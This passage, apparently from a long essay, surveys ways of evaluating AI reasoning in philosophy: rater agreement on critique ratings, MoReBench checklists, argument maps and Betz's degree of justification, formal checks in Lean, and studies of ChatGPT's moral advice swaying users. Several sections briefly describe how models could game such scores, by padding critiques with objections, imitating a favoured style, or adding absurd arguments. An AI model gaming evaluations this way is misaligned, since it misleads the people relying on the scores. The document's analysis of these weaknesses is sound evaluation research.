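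The raters' average losses against the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's loss was 0.169.

The comparison is slightly unfair to GPT-5 because each human's scores are part of the average. With four raters, someone's distance from the group average is only three-quarters of their distance from the average of the other three. Correcting for this would raise the highest final human figure from 0.069 to about 0.092, still much lower than GPT-5's. But GPT-5 didn't get to join the discussion, so it is fairer to compare it with the humans' initial ratings, where the gap between GPT-5 and the least typical human is fairly small.

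Much of the initial disagreement seems to have come from oversights that a second look could fix. Before seeing anyone else's scores, Cooper double-checked most of her own, and this alone reduced her loss against the final average from 0.123 to 0.077. She could consult model judges while she did this, but felt that they helped much less than rereading. Eight hours of talk may also have worn people down, but Cooper's result suggests that this wasn't the main reason for the convergence.

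All but three of the large disagreements shrank to 0.3 or less. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was true ended up agreeing closely on how strong the critique was. We would expect this if the thesis were true, but it is a single case. In a direct test, the same people would rate both the critiques and the conclusions, to see which they disagreed about more. The published figures cover only the critiques.

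### When the argument is an intuition

One disagreement that survived was over a critique of the view that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only active interference by others can restrict freedom. According to the critique, it seems odd that someone whose government removes their legs at birth would count as unfree to walk, while someone born without legs would not. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while the other three raters gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78.

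The raters understood the comparison equally well, but some found it more compelling than others did. People's intuitions about such cases are often closely tied to the conclusions they already accept, so rating the argument comes close to rating the conclusion. Cooper and colleagues say that differing intuitions caused much less disagreement than differing interpretations did, but that different raters might have produced a different result.

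Raters' intuitions could matter a great deal for teletransportation. Everybody should give the two-copies argument a high score as a critique of the simple rule. But the objection to the amended rule is an intuition that survival can't depend on a second press of the button. Raters who share it might give the critique 0.8, while others might give it 0.2. Rating arguments works best when they depend mostly on logic, and many of the arguments that keep philosophical debates going don't.

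### What exactly is the argument?

Differences of interpretation were perhaps the biggest source of disagreements that the raters couldn't easily resolve. Some positions have no obvious main conclusion, and a critique that is central on one reading can be a side issue on another. Raters also had to decide how much credit to give a vague critique that points towards a good objection. Models sometimes made a correct point as if by accident, then wrote several sentences showing that they hadn't understood it.

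The missing context can also come from the wider philosophical debate. One position in the dataset is that choosing an embryo that will become a deaf child is morally similar to deafening a newborn. The critique relies on the idea that an act is wrong only if it is worse for some particular person, and the deaf child would otherwise never have existed. Many people find this idea plausible at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. A rater who sets those objections aside will give the critique a much higher score than one who considers them.

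A related problem led to another of the three surviving disagreements. The position is that the state should enforce ethnic mixing in every residential district, by relocating households if necessary. The critique is that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70, because the raters disagreed about whether anyone who held the position would already have considered this objection and accepted the loss of choice.

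Other researchers have found that interpreting texts is hard even for trained readers. Zheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?*, had three people with legal training read 220 opinions by US Supreme Court justices and label the philosophy of law each one leaned towards, such as natural law or legal positivism. The annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.474, though they didn't have to judge whether the opinions were good. Leading models from 2026 agreed with the annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

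Many of these difficulties arise when context is missing, which supports the claim that context makes arguments easier to rate. People who evaluate AI critiques could therefore reduce these difficulties by stating the position's conclusion explicitly and listing the objections its defenders have already accepted or answered.

### One circle of raters

Four of the six raters co-wrote the paper, and the other two appear in its acknowledgments for discussions. All six share an interest in decision theory and AI safety, which are also prominent topics in the dataset. Their agreement could therefore reflect shared training, like that of the five knowledge-first epistemologists, and a week of discussion would not reveal any premise that all six take for granted.

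Outsiders can't easily check, because the dataset isn't public. An early announcement, *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, offered access to people working on AI safety or related research, and called the dataset "half-baked" but of very high quality compared with typical AI datasets. Keeping it private prevents companies from accidentally training models on the answers. A useful test would be to have some critics of this style of philosophy rate the same 52 critiques. If their scores were about as close to the original raters' scores as those were to each other, the worry would mostly disappear.

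### Recognising a style instead of an argument

The raters couldn't see who had written a critique, but it was often obvious when a model had. Cooper and colleagues admit that model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while long critiques by the researchers are almost always strong. A judge could do quite well by recognising the researchers' style.

The size of this effect depends on figures that the paper doesn't give, but it could be substantial. Suppose half the critiques are by models and average 0.20 overall, the other half are by people and average 0.45, and the standard deviation of all the scores is 0.35. A judge that knew only whether a model had written each critique would have a correlation with the human scores of 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.35, or about 0.36, which is 36 points on the newer scale.

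A simple check is to calculate scores separately for critiques by people and critiques by models. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that did part of this by using only human-written critiques, 763 in total. It tested whether training models to avoid risk damaged their judgement of arguments, and found little difference. The researchers had to write their own version of the rating instructions, so their losses can't be compared with those in the original paper. Using only human critiques also doesn't remove all differences in style, because the dataset's creators write differently from, say, the students whose coursework they used.

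Style will matter more if developers use the ratings to train models as well as test them. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* reports evidence that simple fine-tuning can bring out a model's ability to evaluate conceptual reasoning. It suggests using the method to develop reward models, which score another model's responses during training. If a reward model had learned to give higher scores to long critiques in the researchers' style, the other model would learn to write them.

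### A separate checklist for every case

The seven dimensions are the same for every critique, whereas *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, uses a separate checklist for each scenario. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 scenarios, and a second expert reviewed each checklist. In one scenario, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show that they care, and the user asks whether to force it down. In another, an AI research agent could get scarce medicine to sick children by bending the reporting rules.

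Each criterion is a yes-or-no question about the response, such as whether it mentions a certain consideration. Its weight runs from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically detrimental. The researchers wanted a response to score 100 if it meets all the positive criteria and none of the negative ones, and 0 if it does the reverse. A simple formula with this property is

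score = 100 × (weight of positive criteria met + weight of negative criteria avoided) / total weight

where all the weights count as positive numbers. Suppose the list for the unappealing meal has four criteria: considering the friend's feelings (+3), considering honesty (+2), suggesting a compromise (+1) and recommending that the user mock the food (−3). A response that considers the friend's feelings and suggests a compromise, without recommending mockery or mentioning honesty, scores 100 × (3 + 1 + 3) / 9, or about 78.

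Longer responses have more chances to meet criteria. A harder version of the test corrects for this by dividing a model's average score by the average length of its responses in thousands of characters. A model that scores 70 with responses averaging 2,000 characters ends up with 35. The correction is blunt because it also doubles the score of a model whose responses average 500 characters, which is barely enough for a paragraph.

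Checklists produce much better agreement than overall verdicts. When two experts independently checked three models' responses to 100 scenarios against a list of criteria, their kappa was 0.75, compared with an average of 0.17 for journal referees. But these experts were only answering questions like "does the response mention honesty?" The people who wrote the checklist had already answered the harder question of whether honesty matters in the case, and how much.

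The researchers also tested whether the criteria measure quality. For 30 of the cases, six experts deliberately wrote low-, medium- and high-quality reasoning for a randomly assigned conclusion. Five other experts wrote high-quality reasoning for the opposite conclusion. The three levels got significantly different scores, while the high-quality texts on opposite sides averaged 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This is good evidence that one can grade moral reasoning without first deciding which answer is right. It also shows that experts trying to reason well in about 500 words can fall far short of full marks.

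### Listing considerations and weighing them

*MoReBench* concluded that even leading models had serious weaknesses in moral reasoning, and that their results in mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well they would do at it. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that much of the apparent weakness comes from the test.

They had models write a checklist for each case, as the experts had done. On a sample of 100 cases, the checklists by three leading models covered 84% to 89% of what was in the human ones. Four much smaller models covered 81% to 86%, even though their ordinary responses to the same cases had scored only 53 to 58. So the small models could produce the relevant considerations when asked for a list, but left many of them out when answering the question.

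Zhu and Lazar then looked at the wording of the human criteria. The original instructions required each criterion to be something that most good responses would include, whatever line of argument they took. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the criteria as breaking this rule. After two models rewrote them, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. GPT-5.4 proposed the rewrites and was also one of the models tested, but its score rose by 19.6 points, close to the average gain of 18.4, so proposing the rewrites doesn't seem to have given it much of an advantage.

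Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are considerably better at moral reasoning than the original scores suggested. They may be right, but making any test easier raises scores. On the rewritten test, Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, scored 89.0, while Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 84.2. Either the small model reasons about ethics nearly as well as the best ones, or the rewritten test measures something that small models can also do, such as mentioning the relevant points. Researchers could check by applying the new criteria to the texts that experts wrote at three levels of quality. If the criteria no longer separated good reasoning from mediocre reasoning, the rewrite would have removed something valuable.

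When Zhu and Lazar compared human and model criteria that made nearly the same point, they found that the human versions often had additional conditions. Some required the response to identify a consideration and also explain how it affects the overall reasoning. This makes a criterion harder to meet, and a strict reader of the instructions could object that it tests two things at once. But explaining how a consideration affects the conclusion is a large part of weighing it.

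Any score that adds up separate points could reward listing considerations over weighing them. Suppose one response to the friend's dinner names twelve relevant considerations and ends by telling the user to decide what feels right. Another names four, argues that the friend's feelings matter more than a small deception, and recommends eating a modest portion. The second is better advice and probably better philosophy, but the first could score higher because it names more considerations.

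*MoReBench* partly protects against this. About 39% of its criteria concern identifying considerations, and 24% concern integrating them. The rest concern clarity, helpfulness and avoiding harm. If every criterion counted equally, a response that only identified every consideration and avoided all harm would get about 46%, while one that identified fewer than half the considerations but did everything else well could get over 75%. The protection works only if graders are strict, because a sentence like "you should balance honesty against kindness" sounds like weighing but gives no reason to prefer either.

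Under Cooper and colleagues' rubric, ten weak objections don't add up to a strong one, because strength depends on how much of the position they refute together. But a critique with one correct argument and nine wrong ones should get the same score for strength times centrality as the correct argument alone. The wrong arguments reduce its correctness and may reduce its overall score, but a model could still do fairly well by raising every objection it can think of and leaving the reader to find the good one. The rubric penalizes empty text more heavily. It counts a complaint that a position ignores the "nuanced complexities of the issue" as dead weight unless the critique explains which complexities and why they matter.

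Zhu and Lazar accept that rubrics like *MoReBench*'s can't test whether a recommendation coheres with the reasoning before it. *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?* (Kierans, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing this. Twelve leading models had to apply a moral principle to a situation and lay out the steps from the premises to a verdict.

An evaluator could also test a checklist by taking a good response and reversing only its final recommendation. The response would still include the same considerations and the argument that the friend's feelings matter more than a small deception, but the advice would now be to refuse the meal and say exactly why. If the score hardly changes, the checklist isn't measuring whether the reasons support the advice. The equal scores for experts on opposite sides don't rule this out, because a checklist that ignored conclusions would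 have produced them too.

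## Can a map of the arguments measure a contribution?

An argument map breaks a debate into separate claims and marks which claims support or attack others. It can show how the considerations in a response bear on its conclusion, while a checklist can show only which considerations the response mentions. If a model's contribution changes the map, an evaluator can try to measure the change.

### From a debate to a map

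Ada thinks the traveller survives teletransportation. Her argument has two premises, *a* and *b*, and a conclusion, *c*:

- *a*: If exactly one person leaves the machine with an exact copy of the traveller's mind, the traveller survives.
- *b*: Exactly one person leaves the machine with an exact copy of the traveller's mind.
- *c*: The traveller survives.

Ben thinks the traveller dies. He argues from a single premise to the conclusion that *c* is false:

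- *d*: The traveller is a living organism that the scanner destroys.

The philosopher Gregor Betz has developed a formal theory of maps like this one, in which every argument must be deductively valid (Betz 2011, *Revamping Hypothetico-Deductivism*). One argument supports another if its conclusion is equivalent to one of the other's premises, and attacks it if its conclusion contradicts one of those premises. A bare thesis counts as an argument whose only premise is also its conclusion, so Ada's argument supports the thesis *c* and Ben's attacks it.

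The objection that survival can't depend on a second press of the button concludes that *a* is false, so it belongs elsewhere on the map. It attacks Ada's argument without showing that the traveller dies. Readers of an essay can easily miss this difference, but anyone who draws the map has to decide where the objection's arrow points.

### Counting arguments, replies and links

The simplest measure is coverage, the share of the known arguments on a question that a response includes. If a reference map of the teletransportation debate has 20 arguments and a model's summary includes 15, its coverage is 75%. Coverage is a sensible way to test a summary, but it is a poor test of a research paper because a new argument isn't on the reference map and so doesn't raise the score.

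An evaluator could also count the objections a response leaves unanswered. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, call an argument globally sufficient if it counters all the objections to it. They point out that there could be infinitely many, and mention a looser standard that requires authors to answer only the objections they can anticipate. Even then, a count treats a bad reply the same as a good one. If Ada answers Ben by asserting that no person is an organism, the map gains an attack on *d*, and Ben's objection no longer counts as unanswered.

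A model might also link claims that nobody had connected before. Suppose it were the first to notice that Ben's premise fits badly with what many people say about brain transplants, which is that the person seems to go with the brain and leave most of the organism behind. That link would be valuable because it brings evidence from one debate into another. But models can produce thousands of links, most of them worthless. One remedy is to wait and see which ones other people build on. Wachsmuth and colleagues describe a version of PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages, that scores an argument by how other arguments refer to its premises. For a new philosophy paper, those references would take years to accumulate, and an argument can be popular without being good.

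### The share of coherent positions

Betz (2009), in *On degrees of justification*, proposes a measure that uses the whole map at once. A complete position marks every sentence on the map as true or false. It is coherent if it treats equivalent sentences alike, gives contradictory sentences opposite values, and never accepts all of an argument's premises while rejecting its conclusion. The degree of justification of a claim is

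number of coherent complete positions in which the claim is true / number of coherent complete positions

The three sentences in Ada's argument can be true or false in 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways. On its own, the argument rules out the one in which *a* and *b* are true and *c* is false, so seven positions are coherent. In four of these *c* is true, which gives it a degree of justification of 4/7. The software package taupy calculates these figures. Its documentation, *Degrees of justification*, uses an argument of the same form and gives the rejection of *c* the remaining 3/7.

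We can now add Ben's argument from *d* to not-*c*. If *c* is true, *d* must be false, but *a* and *b* can take any values, so there are four positions. If *c* is false, *a* and *b* can't both be true, which leaves three combinations, and *d* can be true or false with each, so there are six positions. *c* is therefore true in 4 of 10 positions, and Ben's objection has lowered its degree of justification from 0.57 to 0.40, as a good objection should.

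Then someone adds a third argument for *c*, from this premise:

- *e*: A wizard has made the traveller immortal.

The argument is valid, since an immortal traveller survives the trip. In the four positions where *c* is true, *e* can be true or false, so those four become eight. In the six where *c* is false, *e* must be false too, so there are still six.

| Arguments on the map | Coherent positions | Positions with *c* true | Degree of justification of *c* |
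|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's | 7 | 4 | 0.57 |
| Ada's and Ben's | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Ada's, Ben's and the wizard | 14 | 8 | 0.57 |

The wizard has completely undone the effect of Ben's objection. With ten such wizards, each from a different tradition, *c* would be true in 4,096 of 4,102 positions, or 99.9%.

This isn't a quirk of the example. Betz has shown that any independent argument for a thesis raises its degree of justification, where "independent" means that the premises are neither equivalent nor contradictory to any sentence already on the map. The size of the increase depends on the number of premises. Adding an independent argument for *c* with *n* premises multiplies the ratio of positions with *c* true to positions with *c* false by

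2ⁿ / (2ⁿ − 1)

The ratio doubles with one premise, rises by a third with two, and rises by only about 3% with five. So an author who spells out five assumptions gets a much smaller increase than one who puts them all in a single sentence, which is close to the opposite of what an evaluator should reward.

Betz recommends the degree of justification as a measure of robustness, because someone who holds a thesis with a high degree of justification can revise many other beliefs without giving it up. He doesn't claim that it is the probability that the thesis is true, or that all coherent positions are equally likely. He does mention simulated debates suggesting that it may indicate closeness to the truth. That could hold for debaters who argue in good faith, but a model trained to raise the number would soon learn to do so with absurd arguments.

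### Where would the weights come from?

The obvious repair is to rule out silly premises. Betz's definition already allows this, because we can calculate the degree of justification conditional on background knowledge. If everyone agrees that *e* is false, we discard the positions in which it is true, and the degree of justification of *c* returns to 4 out of 10.

Ada and Ben also agree about *b*, since both accept that one person with the traveller's mind walks out of the machine on Mars. If we take *b* as true and *e* as false, four coherent positions remain, and *c* is true in two of them, so the measure now gives a tie. It correctly removes everything the two sides agree on, but it doesn't show whether *a* or *d* is more plausible. If we also took *a* as given, *c* would be certain, and if we took *d* as given instead, *c* would be impossible.

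A more flexible approach gives each premise a weight between 0 and 1 and counts positions in proportion to their weights. If the wizard gets 0.01 and every other sentence 0.5, adding the wizard's argument raises *c* only from 40% to 40.2%. This solves the problem of silly premises, but somebody has to choose the weights for the serious ones. With *b* certain, *e* ruled out and *c* starting at 0.5, the weighted share of positions in which *c* is true is

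(1 − weight of *d*) / [(1 − weight of *d*) + (1 − weight of *a*)]

If Ada gives *a* a weight of 0.9 and *d* a weight of 0.1, she gets 0.9. Ben reverses the weights and gets 0.1. Both calculate correctly, and each gets back the opinion they started with.

An evaluator could take the weights from a survey of philosophers, but the result would largely repeat the survey, and philosophers are split on this question. If the evaluator asked a model for the weights instead, the evaluator would have to rely on the model's judgement.

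A better use of weights is to test whether people's beliefs fit together. Betz's *Evaluating dialectical structures with bayesian methods* treats a map as a set of constraints on how confident a person can coherently be. For a valid argument, the doubt about the conclusion can't exceed the total doubt about the premises. If Ada is 90% confident in premise *a* and 95% confident in premise *b*, her doubts add up to 15%, so she should be at least 85% confident in the conclusion *c*. If she is only 60% confident in *c*, she has to change something, but she can decide what.

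An evaluator could therefore measure a new argument by asking philosophers how confident they are in each claim, then counting how many hold a combination of beliefs that the argument shows to be incoherent. The wizard argument scores zero because nobody believes the wizard exists, while the argument that the button objection relies on could score quite well. Philosophers might accept a premise only because its wording is ambiguous, so the evaluator should let them reread the premises before counting.

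### Fifteen dimensions of quality

Whether a premise deserves belief is only one part of an argument's quality. Wachsmuth and colleagues drew on theories of argument from Aristotle onwards to list 15 dimensions, of which one is overall quality and the other 14 fall into three groups:

| Group | Main dimension | More specific dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Cogency | Whether the premises are acceptable, relevant to the conclusion and sufficient for it |
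| Rhetorical | Effectiveness | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriate style, arrangement |
| Dialectical | Reasonableness | Whether the whole audience could accept the argument, whether it helps to resolve the issue, whether it answers objections |

A map of the arguments can help a grader judge relevance, sufficiency and replies to objections. It leaves out emotional appeal and credibility, which is an advantage if the evaluator worries that confident prose will sway graders. But it also leaves out clarity, and a philosophical text that nobody can follow has failed even if someone could draw a good map of what its author meant.

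Three experts rated 320 arguments on all 15 dimensions, and Wachsmuth and colleagues warn that many of the dimensions are subjective. They also cite earlier work on student essays, in which graders' marks for argument strength were within one point of each other on a seven-point scale in 67% of cases. This agreement is modest because marks that cluster around the middle of a scale will often be that close by chance.

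Researchers don't always agree even on what the dimensions cover. For *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), annotators sorted the quality measures in existing datasets into a similar scheme. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was perfect for logical cogency and at least 0.70 for the other broad categories, but it averaged only 0.52 across all 23 categories. One clear disagreement was about where fallacies belong. These figures measure agreement about how to categorize quality measures. People who agree on what a category covers can still disagree about how well a particular argument does on it.

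### How well can models draw the map?

Drawing maps by hand is slow, so an evaluator with hundreds of essays would want a model to do it. The main difficulty is that authors leave parts of their arguments unstated. *Logical Embeddings for Argument Analysis* (2026) notes that arguments in ordinary language don't come with explicit sets of premises or formal conclusions.

Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, describe one of the most thorough attempts, a system called GAAR. It works in a loop:

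1. A model looks for fallacies in a text, then writes out its premises, including unstated ones, and its conclusion.
2. The model translates these sentences into formal logic.
3. A program called a solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and removes any premises that no proof needs.
4. The model translates the formal sentences back into English.
5. A model judge compares the result with the original text, looking for misstated, missing and unnecessary premises.

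If a reconstruction fails a check, the system tries again. Arguments that commit a formal fallacy skip the solver's check because they are invalid. *ReviewScore* (2025) used an earlier system of this kind to reconstruct the arguments in peer reviews.

When Ryu and colleagues asked six models or model settings to reconstruct arguments directly, between 39% and 81% of the reconstructions were valid. All of GAAR's were valid, but they were barely more faithful to the original texts than those of the best of these models. Excluding ties, the judge chose OpenAI's GPT-5.2 over the main version of GAAR in 48.8% of comparisons. A human expert agreed with 89.2% of the 120 judge decisions they checked, so such a small difference is weak evidence that GAAR is more faithful. The expert also found that 99.0% of 209 translations into logic were correct.

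The perfect validity is less impressive than it sounds, because anyone can make an argument valid by adding the premise "if these premises are true, then the conclusion is true". Suppose someone argues that the copy must be the traveller because it remembers stepping into the booth. If we add the premise that a copy that remembers stepping into the booth is the traveller, the argument becomes valid, but Ada and Ben's whole disagreement is about the premise we added. GAAR adds premises like this to arguments that were never meant to be deductive. This is a reasonable way to display them, but their validity is then not evidence that the author argued well.

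These figures come from debate handbooks, opinion pieces and model-written arguments, not from philosophical prose. Even in these texts, which averaged about 270 words, a model classified 41% of the reconstructed premises as unstated in the original. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for full philosophy papers, which are much longer and often discuss views that their authors reject. To get them, a researcher could take papers with numbered premises, rewrite those passages as ordinary paragraphs and check whether a model recovers the original list.

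Some texts allow more than one argument map, even if the mapmaker makes no mistakes. Cacean (2024), in *Content Analysis of Argumentation Structures*, argues that no improvement in the coding rules can rule this out. Readers can differ about which claim a sentence makes, how finely to divide the text, and which claims support which.

These choices change the measures. If one coder treats Ada's premises as two sentences, her argument alone gives *c* a degree of justification of 4/7, or 0.57. Another coder might join them with an "and" to make a single premise, and the same argument would then give *c* 2/3, or 0.67.

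Cacean treats each map the way natural scientists treat a noisy measurement, as a random draw from the maps that trained coders would produce. Statistical tests then show whether maps of two texts differ by more than coders' maps of the same text do. An evaluator could apply this to a model's contribution by having ten people map the debate before and after it. If the measured improvement is 0.05 but coders' maps of the same text typically differ by 0.10, a single pair of maps is no evidence of improvement.

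Betz is also training open models to analyse arguments better, in a project called Argunauts. Strohmaier cites it as an exception to philosophers' neglect of such uses of AI. *Argunauts Training Phase I* describes training data built partly from more than 1,000 argument maps, each with several hundred claims. *Argunauts Training Phase II* adds material on Z3, a solver that can check whether arguments are valid. *Argunauts Training Phase III* (2025) describes rewarding the model for outputs that a program can verify. This approach has worked very well in mathematics, but a program can check whether a reconstruction is valid much more easily than whether an author would recognise it as their argument.

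### What a formal check certifies

Lean can't certify that formal sentences are faithful translations of English ones, and translation can go wrong even in mathematics. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, gives a plausible but faulty formal statement of Fermat's Last Theorem: aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

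Some formal proofs also prove less than readers may assume. Xena points out that of 290 OpenAI theorems released with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did.

Axiom, an AI company, produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. According to Xena, the strongest evidence that those definitions are right is that Axiom's system managed to prove the theorem, presumably because a mistake in them would probably have made the statement false. Philosophers mostly lack this safeguard. The proof of a philosophical argument takes only a few lines, so a mistranslated argument is usually just as easy to prove as a correct one.

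The argument that the copy's memories make it the person who stepped into the booth uses "remember" in two senses, seeming to remember and really remembering. If a translator writes the same symbol for both, Lean will accept the proof. If the translator uses a different symbol for each, the proof fails. Lean checks both translations correctly, but only the second reveals the equivocation, and the translator had to notice the two senses before writing it.

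The argument from two copies also depends on how "is the traveller" is translated. It produces a contradiction if the phrase means identity, but not if it means only that the traveller lives on in someone, in a sense that lets a person live on in two people at once. Both versions are easy to formalise. Much of the disagreement between Parfit and his critics is about which version captures what people want to know when they ask whether they would survive.

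Pensatura, the prototype that Graham Clay and Caleb Ontiveros are building, partly addresses this. It keeps rival interpretations of a text along with their sources, and it separates improved versions of an argument from what the author argued. It also allows grounds for and objections to the claim that the premises support the conclusion, so a critic who thinks Lean has checked the wrong sentence can record that objection on the map. The system also includes machinery for assessing probabilities, which will need a source of weights.

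Pensatura processes about two billion tokens (words or pieces of words) a day, and Clay expects this to reach hundreds of billions by the end of March 2027. At that scale, the number of arguments or links on its map would mostly reflect its budget. Clay is asking philosophers to help work out what would make its output a success.

### Letting principles and judgements adjust

The measures so far hold people's commitments fixed, but philosophers often change some of theirs in response to a good argument. Reflective equilibrium is the method of adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases to each other until they fit. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun formalised this method as a model that runs on one of Betz's maps.

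The model starts with a set of initial commitments. It chooses the theory that does best given those commitments, then the commitments that do best given that theory, and repeats the two steps until nothing changes. At each step it tries to maximise

*w*₁ × account + *w*₂ × systematicity + *w*₃ × faithfulness

where the weights add up to 1. Account measures how well the theory's implications match the current commitments. Systematicity measures how much the theory implies relative to the number of its principles, and faithfulness measures how close the current commitments are to the initial ones.

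Suppose someone begins with the three incompatible claims about copying: a single copy is the traveller, neither of two copies is, and the existence of other people makes no difference. Accepting the theory that people are organisms would mean giving up the first claim, and accepting Ada's amended rule would mean giving up the third. Either way they lose one commitment, so the two options are equal in faithfulness. The result may then depend on systematicity, and therefore partly on which sentences the mapmaker happened to include.

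An evaluator could run the model with and without a new argument, varying the initial commitments and the weights. An argument that changes the outcome in most runs is probably important to the debate, provided its premises are plausible. One that changes it only when systematicity has a weight of 0.8 is less impressive. Computers are well suited to this kind of search, and Strohmaier expects AI systems to consider thousands of options and help establish which positions can reach a "rational equilibrium". The model shows which theory a set of commitments leads to, but people who start from different commitments may still end up with different theories.

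### Do maps help people reason?

A map may help readers and graders understand an argument even if no number calculated from it is trustworthy. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) studied a 12-week seminar at Princeton in which first-year students mapped arguments from philosophy papers. The students worked in small groups, spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets, and got detailed feedback.

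The 105 seminar students and 56 other students took a logical reasoning test from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, at the start and end of the semester. On average, the seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the others 0.5 more. The difference in improvement was 0.71 standard deviations, which is large for a single course.

In a second comparison, a grader marked 15 essays by seminar students and 44 by students in a philosophy lecture course without knowing who had written them. The seminar students' essays scored 0.87 standard deviations higher overall. The largest gap was in understanding of the arguments, where the seminar essays averaged 7.5 and the lecture course essays 5.8.

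But the students weren't assigned to the seminar at random, and the controls had no intensive training in analysing arguments without diagrams. The benefit could have come from the feedback and hours of practice. Boggess and Bendit-Shtull's *Analysis of Argument Visualization Study* adjusted the LSAT results for measured differences between the groups and still found a benefit of 1.4 to 1.7 questions, close to the original estimate of 1.5. It also calculated that an unmeasured factor could explain the result if it made students 1.6 times as likely to take the seminar. One such factor would be knowing that they were weak at logic and had more to gain.

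An experiment by Cullen and Sharma comes closer to isolating the effect of the diagram. Participants read an argument for a border wall, either as prose or as a map. Another group saw a jumbled map, which looked similar but whose claims were rearranged so that it contained no argument. People who read the prose or saw the jumbled map judged the argument according to their politics. Among those who saw the jumbled map, opponents of the wall rated the argument's intelligence at 3.6 on average, while supporters rated it at 4.8. So the look of a map isn't enough to make people judge an argument more fairly, and the benefit of the proper map probably came from its structure.

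Some developers now have models produce maps of their own answers. *Glassbox* (2026) presents a system that does this in several formats. It reports that accuracy on three question-answering tests mostly stayed close to that of ordinary step-by-step answers, and that the largest drop was about five percentage points. The maps show the reasoning that the model states, which may differ from the computation that produced the answer. This possible difference matters a lot when deciding whether to trust the model's conclusion, but less when judging whether the stated argument is good.

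Glassbox describes a plan to insert errors and study whether maps help people find them. The same experiment would work well with philosophical essays. Half the graders would get an essay about teletransportation with one broken step, and the other half would get the same essay with a map. If the second group finds the broken step more often, evaluators should give graders maps, whatever they decide about degrees of justification.

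## What does a change in users' beliefs show?

Researchers can use rubrics and maps to assess a text, but they can also measure how it changes readers' beliefs. The usual method is to ask people for their credence in a claim, meaning how confident they are in it from 0 to 100, before and after they talk to a model about it. Suppose a group's average credence that the traveller survives teletransportation rises from 40 to 52 during a conversation. Some of that rise may come from being asked the question, which makes people think harder about it. Researchers therefore randomly assign some participants to a control group, who talk to the model about something unrelated, such as gardening. If the control group's average rises from 40 to 43, the estimated effect of the conversation is 12 − 3 = 9 points. Asking everyone again a few weeks later shows how much of the effect lasts.

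Those nine points measure persuasion. The group has moved closer to the truth if the traveller survives and further from it if the traveller dies, but the data are the same in both cases. A larger sample or a longer follow-up would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't show whether the change was an improvement.

### Advice about the trolley

In *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT several times in December 2022, in slightly different words, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and showed each participant one of them, along with a trolley case. They told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor.

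The advice changed people's judgments in both the switch case and the bridge case, where saving the five means pushing a stranger off a bridge. Most participants didn't notice its influence, and 80% said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. But the judgments participants said they would have made on their own differed according to which advice they had read.

In a follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) tested whether ChatGPT's arguments were responsible for the change in users' judgments. They used one answer in favor of pushing the stranger and one against, but showed half of the 1,269 participants only the sentence that gave the verdict. The table shows the percentage who thought it was right to push.

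| Advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with an argument (original study) | 63 | 25 | 38 |
| ChatGPT, with an argument | 70 | 27 | 43 |
| ChatGPT, verdict only | 77 | 23 | 54 |
| Moral advisor, with an argument | 75 | 18 | 57 |
| Moral advisor, verdict only | 78 | 19 | 59 |

The differences between advice with and without an argument are small enough to be due to chance. An evaluator who tested only the full answers would have seen a gap of 43 points and might have credited ChatGPT's reasoning, but a single sentence of advice without an argument had at least as large an effect. Krügel and colleagues suspect that people facing a dilemma welcome any advice that gets them out of it.

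The gaps in the original study may be too large because the researchers analysed only the 767 of 1,851 participants who later remembered both who had advised them and what the advice was. Excluding people who rejected the advice and then misremembered it as agreeing with them would make the advice look more influential than it was. Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, also found that ChatGPT's advice had about as much influence as an expert's, but that it didn't affect some decisions, particularly those based on negative emotions.

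Newer studies disagree about how much an AI's reasons matter. In Landes, Francis and Everett's *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (2026), people rated human advisors on everyday moral dilemmas as more trustworthy than AI models but followed the models' advice just as much. Good reasons made people no more likely to follow advice than no reasons at all, although patently absurd reasons may have made them less likely to. By contrast, *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) reports that AI recommendations with reasoning influenced moral judgments about as much as human social pressure did, while unexplained recommendations had less influence.

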